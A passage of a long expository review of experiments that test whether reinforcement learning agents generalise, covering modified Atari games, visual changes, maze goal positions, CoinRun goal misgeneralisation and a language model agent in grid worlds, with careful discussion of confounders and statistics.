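The tunnel test examined whether agents learn to tunnel through the bricks, as researchers had speculated since 2015 that high-scoring agents do. If a player clears a column of bricks, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce along the ceiling, removing many bricks in quick succession. For each brick, Foley and colleagues removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of complete. An agent that seeks out tunnels should hit that brick quickly, wherever the column is.

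Each agent sent the ball to the same places regardless of where the tunnel was, and the median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The 10-million-step agent favoured the right side of the screen, and the 50-million-step agent favoured the centre column. Tosch and colleagues report a similar pattern. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, cleared a neighbouring column and some bricks at the upper left more slowly, and took about equally long over the rest.

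In ordinary play, an agent that keeps hitting the ball towards the centre will eventually dig a tunnel there and collect the points. An observer can't tell this habit from a strategy without moving the tunnel. The experiment refutes the claim that either agent it tested had learned to tunnel at any position, and it shows that an agent can score 777 points without that ability. It covered only two agents and one training algorithm, so it does not rule out that some other agent has learned to do this.

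### Filled segments and moved enemies in Amidar

Witty and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Toybox, rewrote Amidar in a similar way and called the result Intervenidar. The player earns points for each line segment filled in, and touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. In their opening example, they filled in one segment before play began. This left the player slightly closer to completing the level but cut the trained agent's reward by an order of magnitude.

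They divide the states of a game according to whether the agent could have got there:

- On-policy states are those that the agent encounters with a probability above a small threshold α when it follows its own policy from a normal start.
- Off-policy states are those that it could encounter with a probability above α by following some other policy, but not by following its own.
- Unreachable states are valid under the rules of the game, but no policy leads to them from a normal start with a probability above α.

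A state is valid if the game's rules determine what happens next. In Amidar, a board with one filled segment and the player still at the start is valid, although ordinary play can't reach it. A screen of random pixels doesn't count as an unreachable state, because it doesn't correspond to any arrangement of the player, enemies and segments.

Witty and colleagues say that an agent generalises well to a set of states if, at every state in the set, its estimate of future reward is within δ of the reward it goes on to earn, and that reward is within β of the best possible. They call this repetition for on-policy states, interpolation for off-policy states, and extrapolation for unreachable states. An ordinary test in the training environment measures only repetition.

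They produced off-policy states by letting someone or something else play first. In some tests, the agent took over from a recorded human game or from a different trained agent. In others, it played for a while, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed its own policy. These states can differ from familiar ones in many ways at once, so a failure does not reveal its cause. To produce unreachable states, the researchers changed one kind of feature at a time before play began. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of change, as a check that the altered game could still be learned:

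| Change before play begins | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Fill one to four segments that do not touch | 77% |
| Start the player at a random free location | 90% |

The main agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It did worst when the researchers filled segments or moved the player's starting position. In these tests it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. The benchmark agents earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward under the same changes, so the altered boards do not explain the main agent's failure. The benchmark agent's 14% with enemies removed is harder to interpret. Fewer enemies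 should make the game easier, so that agent may have trained badly, in which case it is a poor benchmark.

In normal play, the errors in the network's reward estimates were small and roughly centred on zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the estimates were always too high. An operator who relied on them to detect trouble would have seen high estimates even while the agent stood still.

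More varied training helped more than anything else the researchers tried. They trained one agent with 50 random actions at the start of each episode, so that it took over from many different positions. It earned almost twice the standard agent's reward when it took over from human players and under all five changes to the board. When one enemy was out of place, this agent's reward came close to that of the agent trained on that condition. Longer training slightly reduced generalisation but raised reward in the unmodified game.

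*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar effect in a navigation task. The agent trained from 40 starting states and was then tested from 40 new ones. Storing more diverse experience improved its results both from starts it could have reached during training and from starts in layouts it had never encountered. However, varied experience does not always help an agent adapt. The Amidar agent with 50 random actions had no consistent advantage when Witty and colleagues retrained part of its network on enemies that moved by a different rule.

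Tosch and colleagues also changed how the enemies in Amidar move, to test whether an agent had learned to avoid them. Besides the original table of positions, they used a rule based on the direction of travel, a rule with random turns, and a rule that made enemies chase the player once they had a line of sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent survived surprisingly well at first, because it used up its jumps early in the game to pass enemies. With jumps disabled, it died quickly under every rule except the original table.

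They conclude that the agents had memorised the enemies' usual paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. The exception for the original table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the table sends displaced enemies back to their usual route, so they would not have stayed close to the player. The quick deaths under the other three rules are more useful.

In a similar test in Space Invaders, the researchers removed two of the three shields that protect the player from enemy fire, and the agent did not change where it spent its time. But random actions score fairly well in their version of the game, so an agent may not need to learn to use shields.

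### Easier versions of Atari games

An agent may fail in a modified game because the modification made the game harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on making games easier. The researchers' tool, HackAtari, edits the console's memory while the original games run. It can stop the cars in Freeway, where the player crosses a road, remove the dangers from Kangaroo, make the opponent in Pong "lazy", or recolour Breakout. The researchers tested standard agents trained only on the original games, without training them further on the variants. The agents systematically performed worse, even on the simplified games.

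To check that the variants were not harder, they ran a study in which people played some of the original games and their variants. The participants were not expert players. The following averages come from three of the games, with random play for comparison:

| Game and variant | Random play, original | Random play, variant | People, original | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, paint-roller player | 1.6 | 1.3 | 115 | 360 |
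| Asterix, Obelix version | 219 | 2,063 | 1,358 | 20,384 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 13 | 0 | 269 | 242 |

Human scores did not collapse in any of the three games, but it is less certain that they improved. In Amidar, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46 to 220 points for the original and from 52 to 930 for the variant, so the variant's interval covers most of the original's. In Asterix, the average human score rose fifteenfold, but random play also scored about nine times as much, so the variant probably awards more points for the same play.

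Raw scores are therefore a poor way to compare the two versions of a game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues use a measure that subtracts the score of random play from each:

performance change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and original games. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means that a player who beat random play in the original does no better than random play in the variant. For people, the formula gives about +2.2 in Amidar and −0.05 in Bank Heist.

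The measure gives about +15 in Asterix, which illustrates that subtracting the random-play score does not correct for a change in the value of points. If every point in the Obelix version were worth nine times as much, a player who lost three quarters of their advantage over random play would still show a performance change of +1.25. The measure works well for variants that leave the scoring alone, such as a recoloured game, but can hide failures in variants that change it.

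People also bring knowledge to these games that the agents had no chance to acquire. Someone who sees that the cars in Freeway have stopped knows from ordinary life that it is safe to cross. Comparing people with agents is therefore an unfair way to judge learning methods, but the purpose here is to show that the variants are playable, and the source of people's knowledge does not affect that.

JAXtari extends this kind of test to more than 45 games, which it rewrites as Toybox did. Testers can change the source code, so they can move Kangaroo's ladders as well as remove its monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three training runs per game, and then tested them on modified versions. Performance fell under most modifications. On several games, agents failed even when the change simplified the game or altered only its appearance.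 The tests took two hours of GPU time in total, compared with 180 for the main training runs.

Delfosse and colleagues caution that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation. For example, JAXtari can turn a bonus into a penalty. An agent whose training has ended gets no reward signal to learn from, so unless the screen shows the new rule, it has no information telling it to avoid what it used to collect. Its low score would result from the changed objective. They recommend reporting changes to the objective separately from changes in appearance, in the game's dynamics and in difficulty.

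### Changing only the appearance

A change in appearance is the easiest of these to isolate, because the rules, the rewards and the best course of action stay the same. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) introduces a simple platform game for this purpose, in which the agent has to travel a set distance to the right. The tester can change the background, the lighting or the character's look without affecting how anything moves.

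The logic of the test is easy to write down. Let ξ stand for the visual settings. In state s, the game shows image o with probability O_ξ(o | s), and the policy then takes action a with probability π(a | o). The probability of each action in each state is therefore

π_ξ(a | s) = the sum over images of π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

The visual setting ξ affects the game only through the policy π_ξ, so any difference in results between two visual settings must come from a difference in π_ξ. When the background changes, the same network in effect follows a different policy.

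Cherepanov and colleagues made 34 pairs of training and test settings, each differing in one visual parameter, and trained ten agents with PPO on each pair. They recorded the best result that each agent reached at any point in training, so the figures are somewhat flattering:

| What changed | Success in training setting | Success in test setting | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |
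| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% | 4% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters | 83% | 11% | 12% |

Success means covering the full distance before time runs out, so an agent that regularly stops just short of the finish scores zero. With image filters, the agents still covered most of the distance they had covered in training, but success fell from 83% to 11%. Recording only success would therefore exaggerate the damage, while recording only distance would hide most of it.

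The row averages also depend on which pairs the researchers chose. They selected the 34 pairs after a pilot study to include both mild and severe failures, and the row for layout colour is based on a single pair. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary visual change would cause a failure.

Agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success when the background became purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19%. Agents trained on three background pictures lost nothing on a fourth. As in Amidar, more varied training made a large difference, and here the test colours were new to both groups trained on colours.

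### States that the agent could never have reached

Foley and colleagues accept that an agent need not handle unreachable states if it will only ever run in its training environment, where they consider it "perfectly reasonable to overfit". The original Amidar, for example, never starts with a filled segment, so an agent that stands still when it starts with one has not failed at anything it was trained to do. But the researchers hold that claims about higher-level reasoning or generalisation need more than a run in the training environment. A claim that an agent has learned to dig tunnels or avoid enemies covers boards that the agent has never seen, so failure on a single such board can refute it.

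Witty and colleagues add a practical reason to use unreachable states. An evaluator often has no record of an agent's training, especially if the company that made it keeps its methods secret. A reachable state may have come up thousands of times in training, so success there could come from memory. If the state was unreachable in the training environment, the evaluator knows the agent has never been in it.

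Rejecting the filled-segment test because the agent could not have reached that state would also mean rejecting nearly all held-out tests. *Explore-Go* (2024) applies the distinction between reachable and unreachable states to the starting states of test levels, and points out that an unreachable start can come from the same distribution as the training starts. Held-out mazes are an example. No sequence of moves in one maze changes its walls into those of another, so every state of a new maze is unreachable from the training mazes. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) notes that only tests with unreachable starts require an agent to generalise to states that it can never encounter during training.

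A better version of the objection is that the changed state may not belong to the task class. A new maze clearly belongs if the agent is supposed to solve mazes. Whether a partly filled Amidar board belongs depends on how people intend to use the agent, or what they claim about it. Horizontal launches in Breakout don't belong, because no player could score from them.

The objection doesn't apply to many failures, because they occur in states that the agent could have reached. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show how even an agent that behaves optimally in training can fail in such states. Their agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of a maze, but can remember it. It has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 for the correct goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 at every step.

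At first, the agent must remember the signal to choose a goal. Once it has learned to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, it can identify the correct goal from its location alone. It can then forget the signal without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues call this effect policy confounding because the policy itself creates the correlation between location and goal.

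The test for this problem was to put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. They could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average return fell. The agents could have taken the same route in the original maze by moving up or down, but they had stopped taking such routes during training, so they were no longer rewarded for remembering the signal. Running the trained agents in the original maze, however many times, would not have revealed the problem.

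## Moving the goal in mazes

Moving only the goal of a maze can show whether an agent has learned to reach the goal or to go to the goal's usual place. If it has learned to reach the goal, it should succeed wherever the goal is, although long routes may lower its success somewhat. If it has learned to go to the usual place, it should fail more often the farther the goal is from that place.

### Fixed and random goals in first-person mazes

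*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) varied the goal, the start and the map in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game in which the agent sees the maze only from its own position. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, then reappears at a starting point. The goal stays where it was, so an agent that remembers the way can return many times within an episode of 1,200 steps.

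The researchers used two measures. The first compares how long the agent takes to find the goal initially with how long it takes on later visits. If the agent reaches the goal N times, at steps τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N, then

search ratio = (N − 1) · τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

An agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 takes 300 steps to find it and 100 steps for each return, so its search ratio is 300 / 100 = 3. A ratio near 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again.

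The second measure, the distance ratio, covers only the trips after the first visit. It divides the total distance the agent travelled by the total length of the shortest routes, which the researchers approximated from the map's grid. A ratio of 1 means the agent took the shortest route every time.

The agents trained in five stages of increasing difficulty. A random goal moved at the start of each episode, and random maps came from a set of 1,000.

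| Goal | Start | Map | Search ratio | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | About 1 | About 1 |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | About 1 | About 1 |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Random | About 1 | Far above 1 |

With a fixed goal, a search ratio of 1 is expected because the agent learned the location during training and has nothing to search for. It takes nearly the shortest route from any start. With a random goal on a familiar map, the agent returned to the goal faster than it first reached it, but its routes were longer than necessary. With random maps, it returned no faster, even though the researchers tested it on ten of its training maps. Unfamiliar walls therefore can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

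Dhiman and colleagues also tested agents on 100 maps that were not in the training set. Average reward was higher with 100 training maps than with 10, but did not rise further with 500 or 1,000. The search ratio again showed no evidence that the agents used what they had learned about a map. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned a general way of exploring, and that 100 maps were enough to learn it.

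Two hand-made maps each offered one choice between a short route and a long one. On the first, a square loop, an agent trained on 1,000 maps took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (± 12.8%), because it set off in whichever direction it was facing. The second map put the choice at a junction, where the initial direction did not matter. There the agent took the shorter route 42.6% of the time (± 35.1%), a spread too wide to rule out a substantial preference for either route.

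These experiments show that reaching a fixed goal efficiently is weak evidence that an agent can find goals in general. However, Dhiman and colleagues trained agents separately for the different stages, so the fixed-goal and random-goal results differ in training as well as testing. They did not move the goal for an agent trained with a fixed one. They also averaged over random goals, so their results do not show which locations were difficult.

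### Cheese confined to one corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the goal after training. They changed Procgen's Maze so that the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner, and trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent could still find its way through new mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

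Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at the top right, from 1 to 16 cells wide. They tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions succeeded more often on average, but agents still used location as a substitute for the cheese unless the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since even with a small region, an agent that goes straight to the corner often misses the cheese during training.

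The rise in average success could mean that the agent learned to find cheese outside its training region, or only that a larger region contains more of the test positions. In a 25×25 maze, a 5×5 region covers 4% of the grid and a 16×16 region covers 41%. To tell which explanation is right, the tester needs the agent's success rate at each position.

### Success at each cheese position

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a 5×5 region. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route leads to the cheese and one to the top right corner. In many mazes, the two routes begin together and separate at what the researchers call the decision square. In other mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a mouse heading only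 for the corner would reach it anyway.

The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the 5×5 training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. An agent that only knew the way to the corner would have done much worse, because the cheese was never on that route. The agent had learned to pursue cheese in places where it had never encountered any, but not reliably.

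To find out what distinguished the successes from the failures, the team used logistic regression, which fits a formula that converts features of a maze into a probability of success. They tried eleven features, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner. Always predicting success would be right 71.4% of the time. Six of the features did better than this on their own, including these three:

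| Feature | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top right corner | 77.3% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Number of steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |

For each of the three features, the agent succeeded less often when the distance was greater. Together, the features predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly. That is about four tenths fewer errors than always predicting success would make, so most of the failures remain unpredicted. Some may be unpredictable in principle, because the policy chooses its moves partly at random.

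An earlier post with the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reported a fourth useful feature, the distance from the decision square to the corner. Strangely, the mouse seemed more likely to go to the cheese when this distance was greater. A later analysis by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, both members of the team, treated the effect as a statistical artefact. The distances are strongly correlated with each other, which can give a feature the wrong sign in a regression.

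The effect of distance from the corner replicated more consistently. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for 13 agents, with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15 and about 550 mazes each. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner. The agents trained with regions of 1×1 and 2×2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5×5 area.

A heatmap shows the pattern without any regression. The researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes with a decision square and plotted how often it found the cheese against the number of columns and rows between the cheese and the top right corner. They also grouped the positions into 5×5 patches so that each had more runs. The agent always found the cheese in the top right patch, where the cheese had been in training, and found it much less often farther away, though the decline was not linear.

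### Large offsets occur only in large mazes

Maze size is again a confounder in this heatmap. Cheese can be 20 columns from the corner only in a maze at least 21 columns wide, so the patches far from the corner contain fewer runs, all of them from large mazes.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the generator picks every odd size from 3×3 to 25×25 equally often and puts the cheese on any square with equal probability. Before any mazes are discarded, the two extreme patches would look like this:

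| 5×5 patch of cheese positions | Share of all mazes | Sizes of those mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the top right corner | 30% | 56% are 3×3 or 5×5, and 1% are 25×25 |
| Farthest from it | 0.5% | 67% are 25×25, and the rest are 21×21 or 23×23 |

The smallest patch in the actual heatmap held 35 runs, so a success rate near 50% there has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. More random mazes would reduce this error, but they would not separate the effect of distance from that of maze size, because the far patches would still contain only large mazes.

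Maze size could affect success on its own. A large maze has longer routes and more junctions, so a mouse that took the same small share of wrong turns everywhere would fail more often there. The heatmap would then show less success far from the corner even if the corner had no influence on the mouse. The regression does not fully solve this problem, because it accounts for the number of steps to the cheese but does not include maze size among its eleven features.

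The tester can remove this problem by fixing the maze size and choosing where to put the cheese. For example, the tester could use only 25×25 mazes. In Procgen's mazes, every square whose column and row are both even (counting from zero) is open, whatever the wall layout. There are 13 × 13 = 169 such squares, including the mouse's start, so the tester can put the cheese on each of the other 168 in every maze. With 50 wall layouts, this takes 8,400 runs, fewer than the 10,000 random ones, and gives 50 runs per square. Neither maze size nor an unlucky draw of layouts can explain a difference between squares, because every square is tested in the same 50 mazes.

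*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a partial test of this kind on the same agent. The test used 1,000 mazes of size 15×15, all with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 40% of them. At 25×25, success with the cheese in the same corner was "extremely low". The larger mazes also put the cheese farther from the top right corner, 24 rows below it instead of 14, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of size alone. To isolate size, the tester would put the cheese 14 rows below the top right corner in both. The tester would also need to match or record the length of the route, because the mouse would still start farther from the cheese in the larger maze.

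The cleanest published sweep of goal positions is in Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built a maze game in which all mazes are the same size and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. They then made 122 levels with the same walls and starting point for the mouse, but a different cheese position in each, and plotted the average return for each position as a heatmap.

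They made such heatmaps for agents trained with different methods and different shares of levels with the cheese away from the corner, from none to all. The standard method, called domain randomisation, keeps drawing new levels from a fixed distribution. The alternatives concentrate on levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. The agent succeeded at more of the positions as the share of levels with moved cheese increased, or as the method became more advanced.

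With domain randomisation, the agent needed to see moved cheese in about 10% of its training levels before it reliably went to the cheese. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough, and some needed less. Failures on rare levels barely lower the average return, so training that only raises the average does little to correct them. But an agent that ignores moved cheese has high regret on those levels, so a method that selects levels for high regret will train on them more often.

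The heatmaps of Abdel Sadek and colleagues each come from one wall layout and one of the eight agents trained in each condition. In a single layout, the route from the start to each square is fixed. If the agent fails at a square, the cause could be the square's position or an awkward junction on the way. Repeating the sweep with other wall layouts would separate these causes, because the routes to the same square would differ.

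### Goals at increasing distances

Other recent maze experiments sort goals by distance instead of position. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tests agents trained by imitation. Each maze had five tasks, and for each task the researchers placed intermediate goals along the shortest route to the final one. Success fell for all methods beyond a certain distance. In the largest maze, no method ever reached the distant goals, so testing only those goals would have scored every method at zero without showing how far each could get.

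This design controls the start and the maze, and it shows where along a route success begins to fall, but it gives no information about squares off the route. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides distance more coarsely, reporting success separately for goals less than and more than 100 steps away. Two groups can show that success declines with distance, but not where the decline begins.

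In *TW-CRL* (2025), agents learned from demonstrations with the goal in a single cell. In later training and testing, the goal could appear in one cell, in three cells or anywhere in the maze. As the range of possible goals widened, average return fell from 253 to 240 to 221 with the paper's own method, and from 159 to 60 to 55 with GAIL, an older method. The paper does not report success at each goal position, so these averages do not show whether GAIL still worked near the demonstrated cell.

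### A language model in grids of chosen size and density

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, set the size of the grid themselves. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that they ran in MiniGrid without training it on the task. It received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

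They used five grid sizes from 7×7 to 15×15 and six obstacle densities, from an open grid to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, for 3,000 runs in total. Every size occurred equally often with every density, so size and density were uncorrelated.

Their main measure was the share of moves that were optimal according to A*, a standard search algorithm that finds a shortest route. The share fell from 97% on 7×7 grids to 79% on 15×15 grids, and from 100% with no obstacles to 67% in mazes without loops.

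This measure is more detailed than success, but easy to misread. An agent that steps back and forth between two neighbouring cells in a maze never reaches the goal but scores 50%, because every second move is towards it. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, so the agent had 30 moves for a 20-step route. Each move away from the goal takes another move to undo, so the agent could make at most five such moves and still arrive. The other 25 moves, or 83%, had to be towards the goal. An average of 67% is therefore a worse result than it may seem.

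The study also shows that controlling for grid size can change a conclusion about distance. Across all grids, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as the distance to the goal grew to about 20 steps, then became erratic. But long distances occur mainly in large grids with many obstacles. Among grids of the same size and obstacle density, distance had a significant effect only in the larger ones. Size and density had more consistent effects.

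In another test, the researchers moved the goal without changing the difficulty. They swapped it with the start, which keeps the walls and the length of the shortest route the same. They also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference on any measure. An agent that had learned to go to one corner, like the mouse, would probably do much worse after some of them. The result does not show that the model performs equally well at every goal position, because the swap tests only one new position per grid and the researchers averaged over many grids.

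An irrelevant object did affect the model. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs.

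All these grids were fully visible. Arghal and colleagues had also planned to hide the cells the agent had not yet seen, as in the first-person mazes of Dhiman and colleagues. They dropped this plan because GPT-OSS-20B often ran into walls, retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to dead ends. With hidden cells, a tester could not easily tell whether a failure was caused by the goal's position or by the model's poor use of its own history.

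### From where an agent fails to why

If a tester fixes the size, walls and start, and runs the agent often enough with the goal at each square, a heatmap shows the goal positions where the agent fails. It also shows that moving the goal causes the change in success, since the tester changed nothing else directly. But moving the goal also changes its distance from the mouse and from the corner, and the number of junctions on the way.

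Several explanations would fit a heatmap in which the mouse succeeds near the top right corner and fails far from it. The mouse may go to the corner out of habit, respond to cheese only when the cheese is near, or head for the cheese every time but get lost on long routes. If it makes the right move 98% of the time and any mistake ends the attempt, it will complete 82% of 10-step routes and 36% of 50-step routes, wherever the corner is.

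Peli and Alex tested some of these possibilities by editing mazes by hand. They moved walls so that the cheese was more steps from the decision square, without changing any straight-line distances. The mouse then became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move from the decision square instead of final success, so errors accumulating along a longer route cannot explain this result.

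They were less sure that straight-line distance to the cheese had an effect of its own. It was correlated with the number of steps at 0.89, and mazes that change only the straight-line distance are hard to construct. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving straight-line distance out of the regression did not reduce its accuracy. Mini and colleagues nevertheless state in their paper that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. The evidence for that is considerably weaker than for the effect of the number of steps or the distance from the corner.

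Inside the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or grids of internal values, that seemed to track the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced these values with values from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses information about where the cheese is, so the failures do not come from a complete inability to detect it.

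Arghal and colleagues used a related method to examine wrong moves. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal values. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often chose sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the grid. However, some of the agreement must be coincidence, because any error in the reconstructed position of the goal makes different moves correct. Altering the internal values at single layers did not change the model's choices, so the researchers could not confirm that the model uses the information the probe reads.

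The experiment with cheese in the bottom right corner comes closer to identifying a cause. When the cheese is in its training region, one channel near the end of the mouse's network has high values if the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often has high values if the path to the top right corner leads up. Setting this channel to zero raised success in the 1,000 mazes from 40% to 52%, so the channel contributes to the failures. However, in 42% of the mazes the mouse did not find the cheese whether or not the channel was set to zero.

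## Separating the intended goal from cues that accompanied it in training

The mouse learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always in or near that corner during training. A proxy is a cue of this kind, which accompanied the intended goal in training and which the agent may pursue instead. In CoinRun, the likely proxy is the right end of the level. Held-out levels can't show whether an agent seeks the coin or just runs right, because the coin is always at that end, but moving the coin can:

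| Hypothesis | Coin at the right end, as in training | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seeks the coin | It reaches the end and gets the coin | It goes to the coin |
| The agent runs right | It reaches the end and gets the coin | It goes to the end and misses any coin off its route |

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each result:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | seeks the coin) / P(result | runs right)

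Suppose an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right both complete 95% of ordinary levels. Each success multiplies the odds that the tested agent seeks the coin by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so no number of successes changes them. Now suppose the tester puts the coin off the usual route, where an agent that seeks it would get it 90% of the time and one that runs right only 10%. Each miss multiplies the odds that the agent seeks the coin by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so three misses multiply them by 1/729.

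*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies in every training environment. An agent that competently pursues the unintended goal everywhere will then also behave optimally for the intended goal during training, so a training method that can return any capable agent with optimal training behaviour may return this one. If the two goals require very different behaviour in some new environment, the agent will do badly at the intended goal there. The proof shows only that training could produce such an agent, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in practice.

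### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues something other than the rewarded goal on new levels.

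They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents miss it much less often, and larger shares helped more. The same kind of network can therefore learn to seek a moved coin, so the original agents did not fail because the game was too hard.

The number of coins such an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that runs right will collect any coin in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. With this many levels, chance would explain only about 0.6 percentage points of the gap, but the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and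 lava, which could explain the rest. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a better comparison, the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. A tester could measure this influence more easily by placing coins only where an agent running right would miss them.

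### Running right or reaching the wall

Moving the coin rules out one explanation but leaves others. In training, the coin was at the right end of the level, beside a tall wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. To separate these two hypotheses, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times it got there. By the formula for tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of exceptions is 2.6%.

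PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. In the permeable-wall test, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

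### Colour against shape and keys against chests

Cues other than location can also accompany a goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually chose the gem. It did so in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. This is a clear preference, given a sampling error of about six percentage points.

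The reason for the preference is less clear, because the two objects differ in both colour and shape. The agent may follow yellow, avoid red, or find the gem's shape easier to detect. If it still preferred the gem when offered a red gem and a red line, matching colour could not be the explanation.

In both CoinRun and the line maze, the proxy coincided perfectly with the goal in training. Keys and Chests, which the same researchers adapted from the Procgen game Heist, tests a looser connection between the two. The agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which requires one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. The test reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

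The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than rewards. They don't report how often each behaviour occurred, so this test is weaker than the other two as a measurement.

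### Loss of skill or pursuit of a proxy

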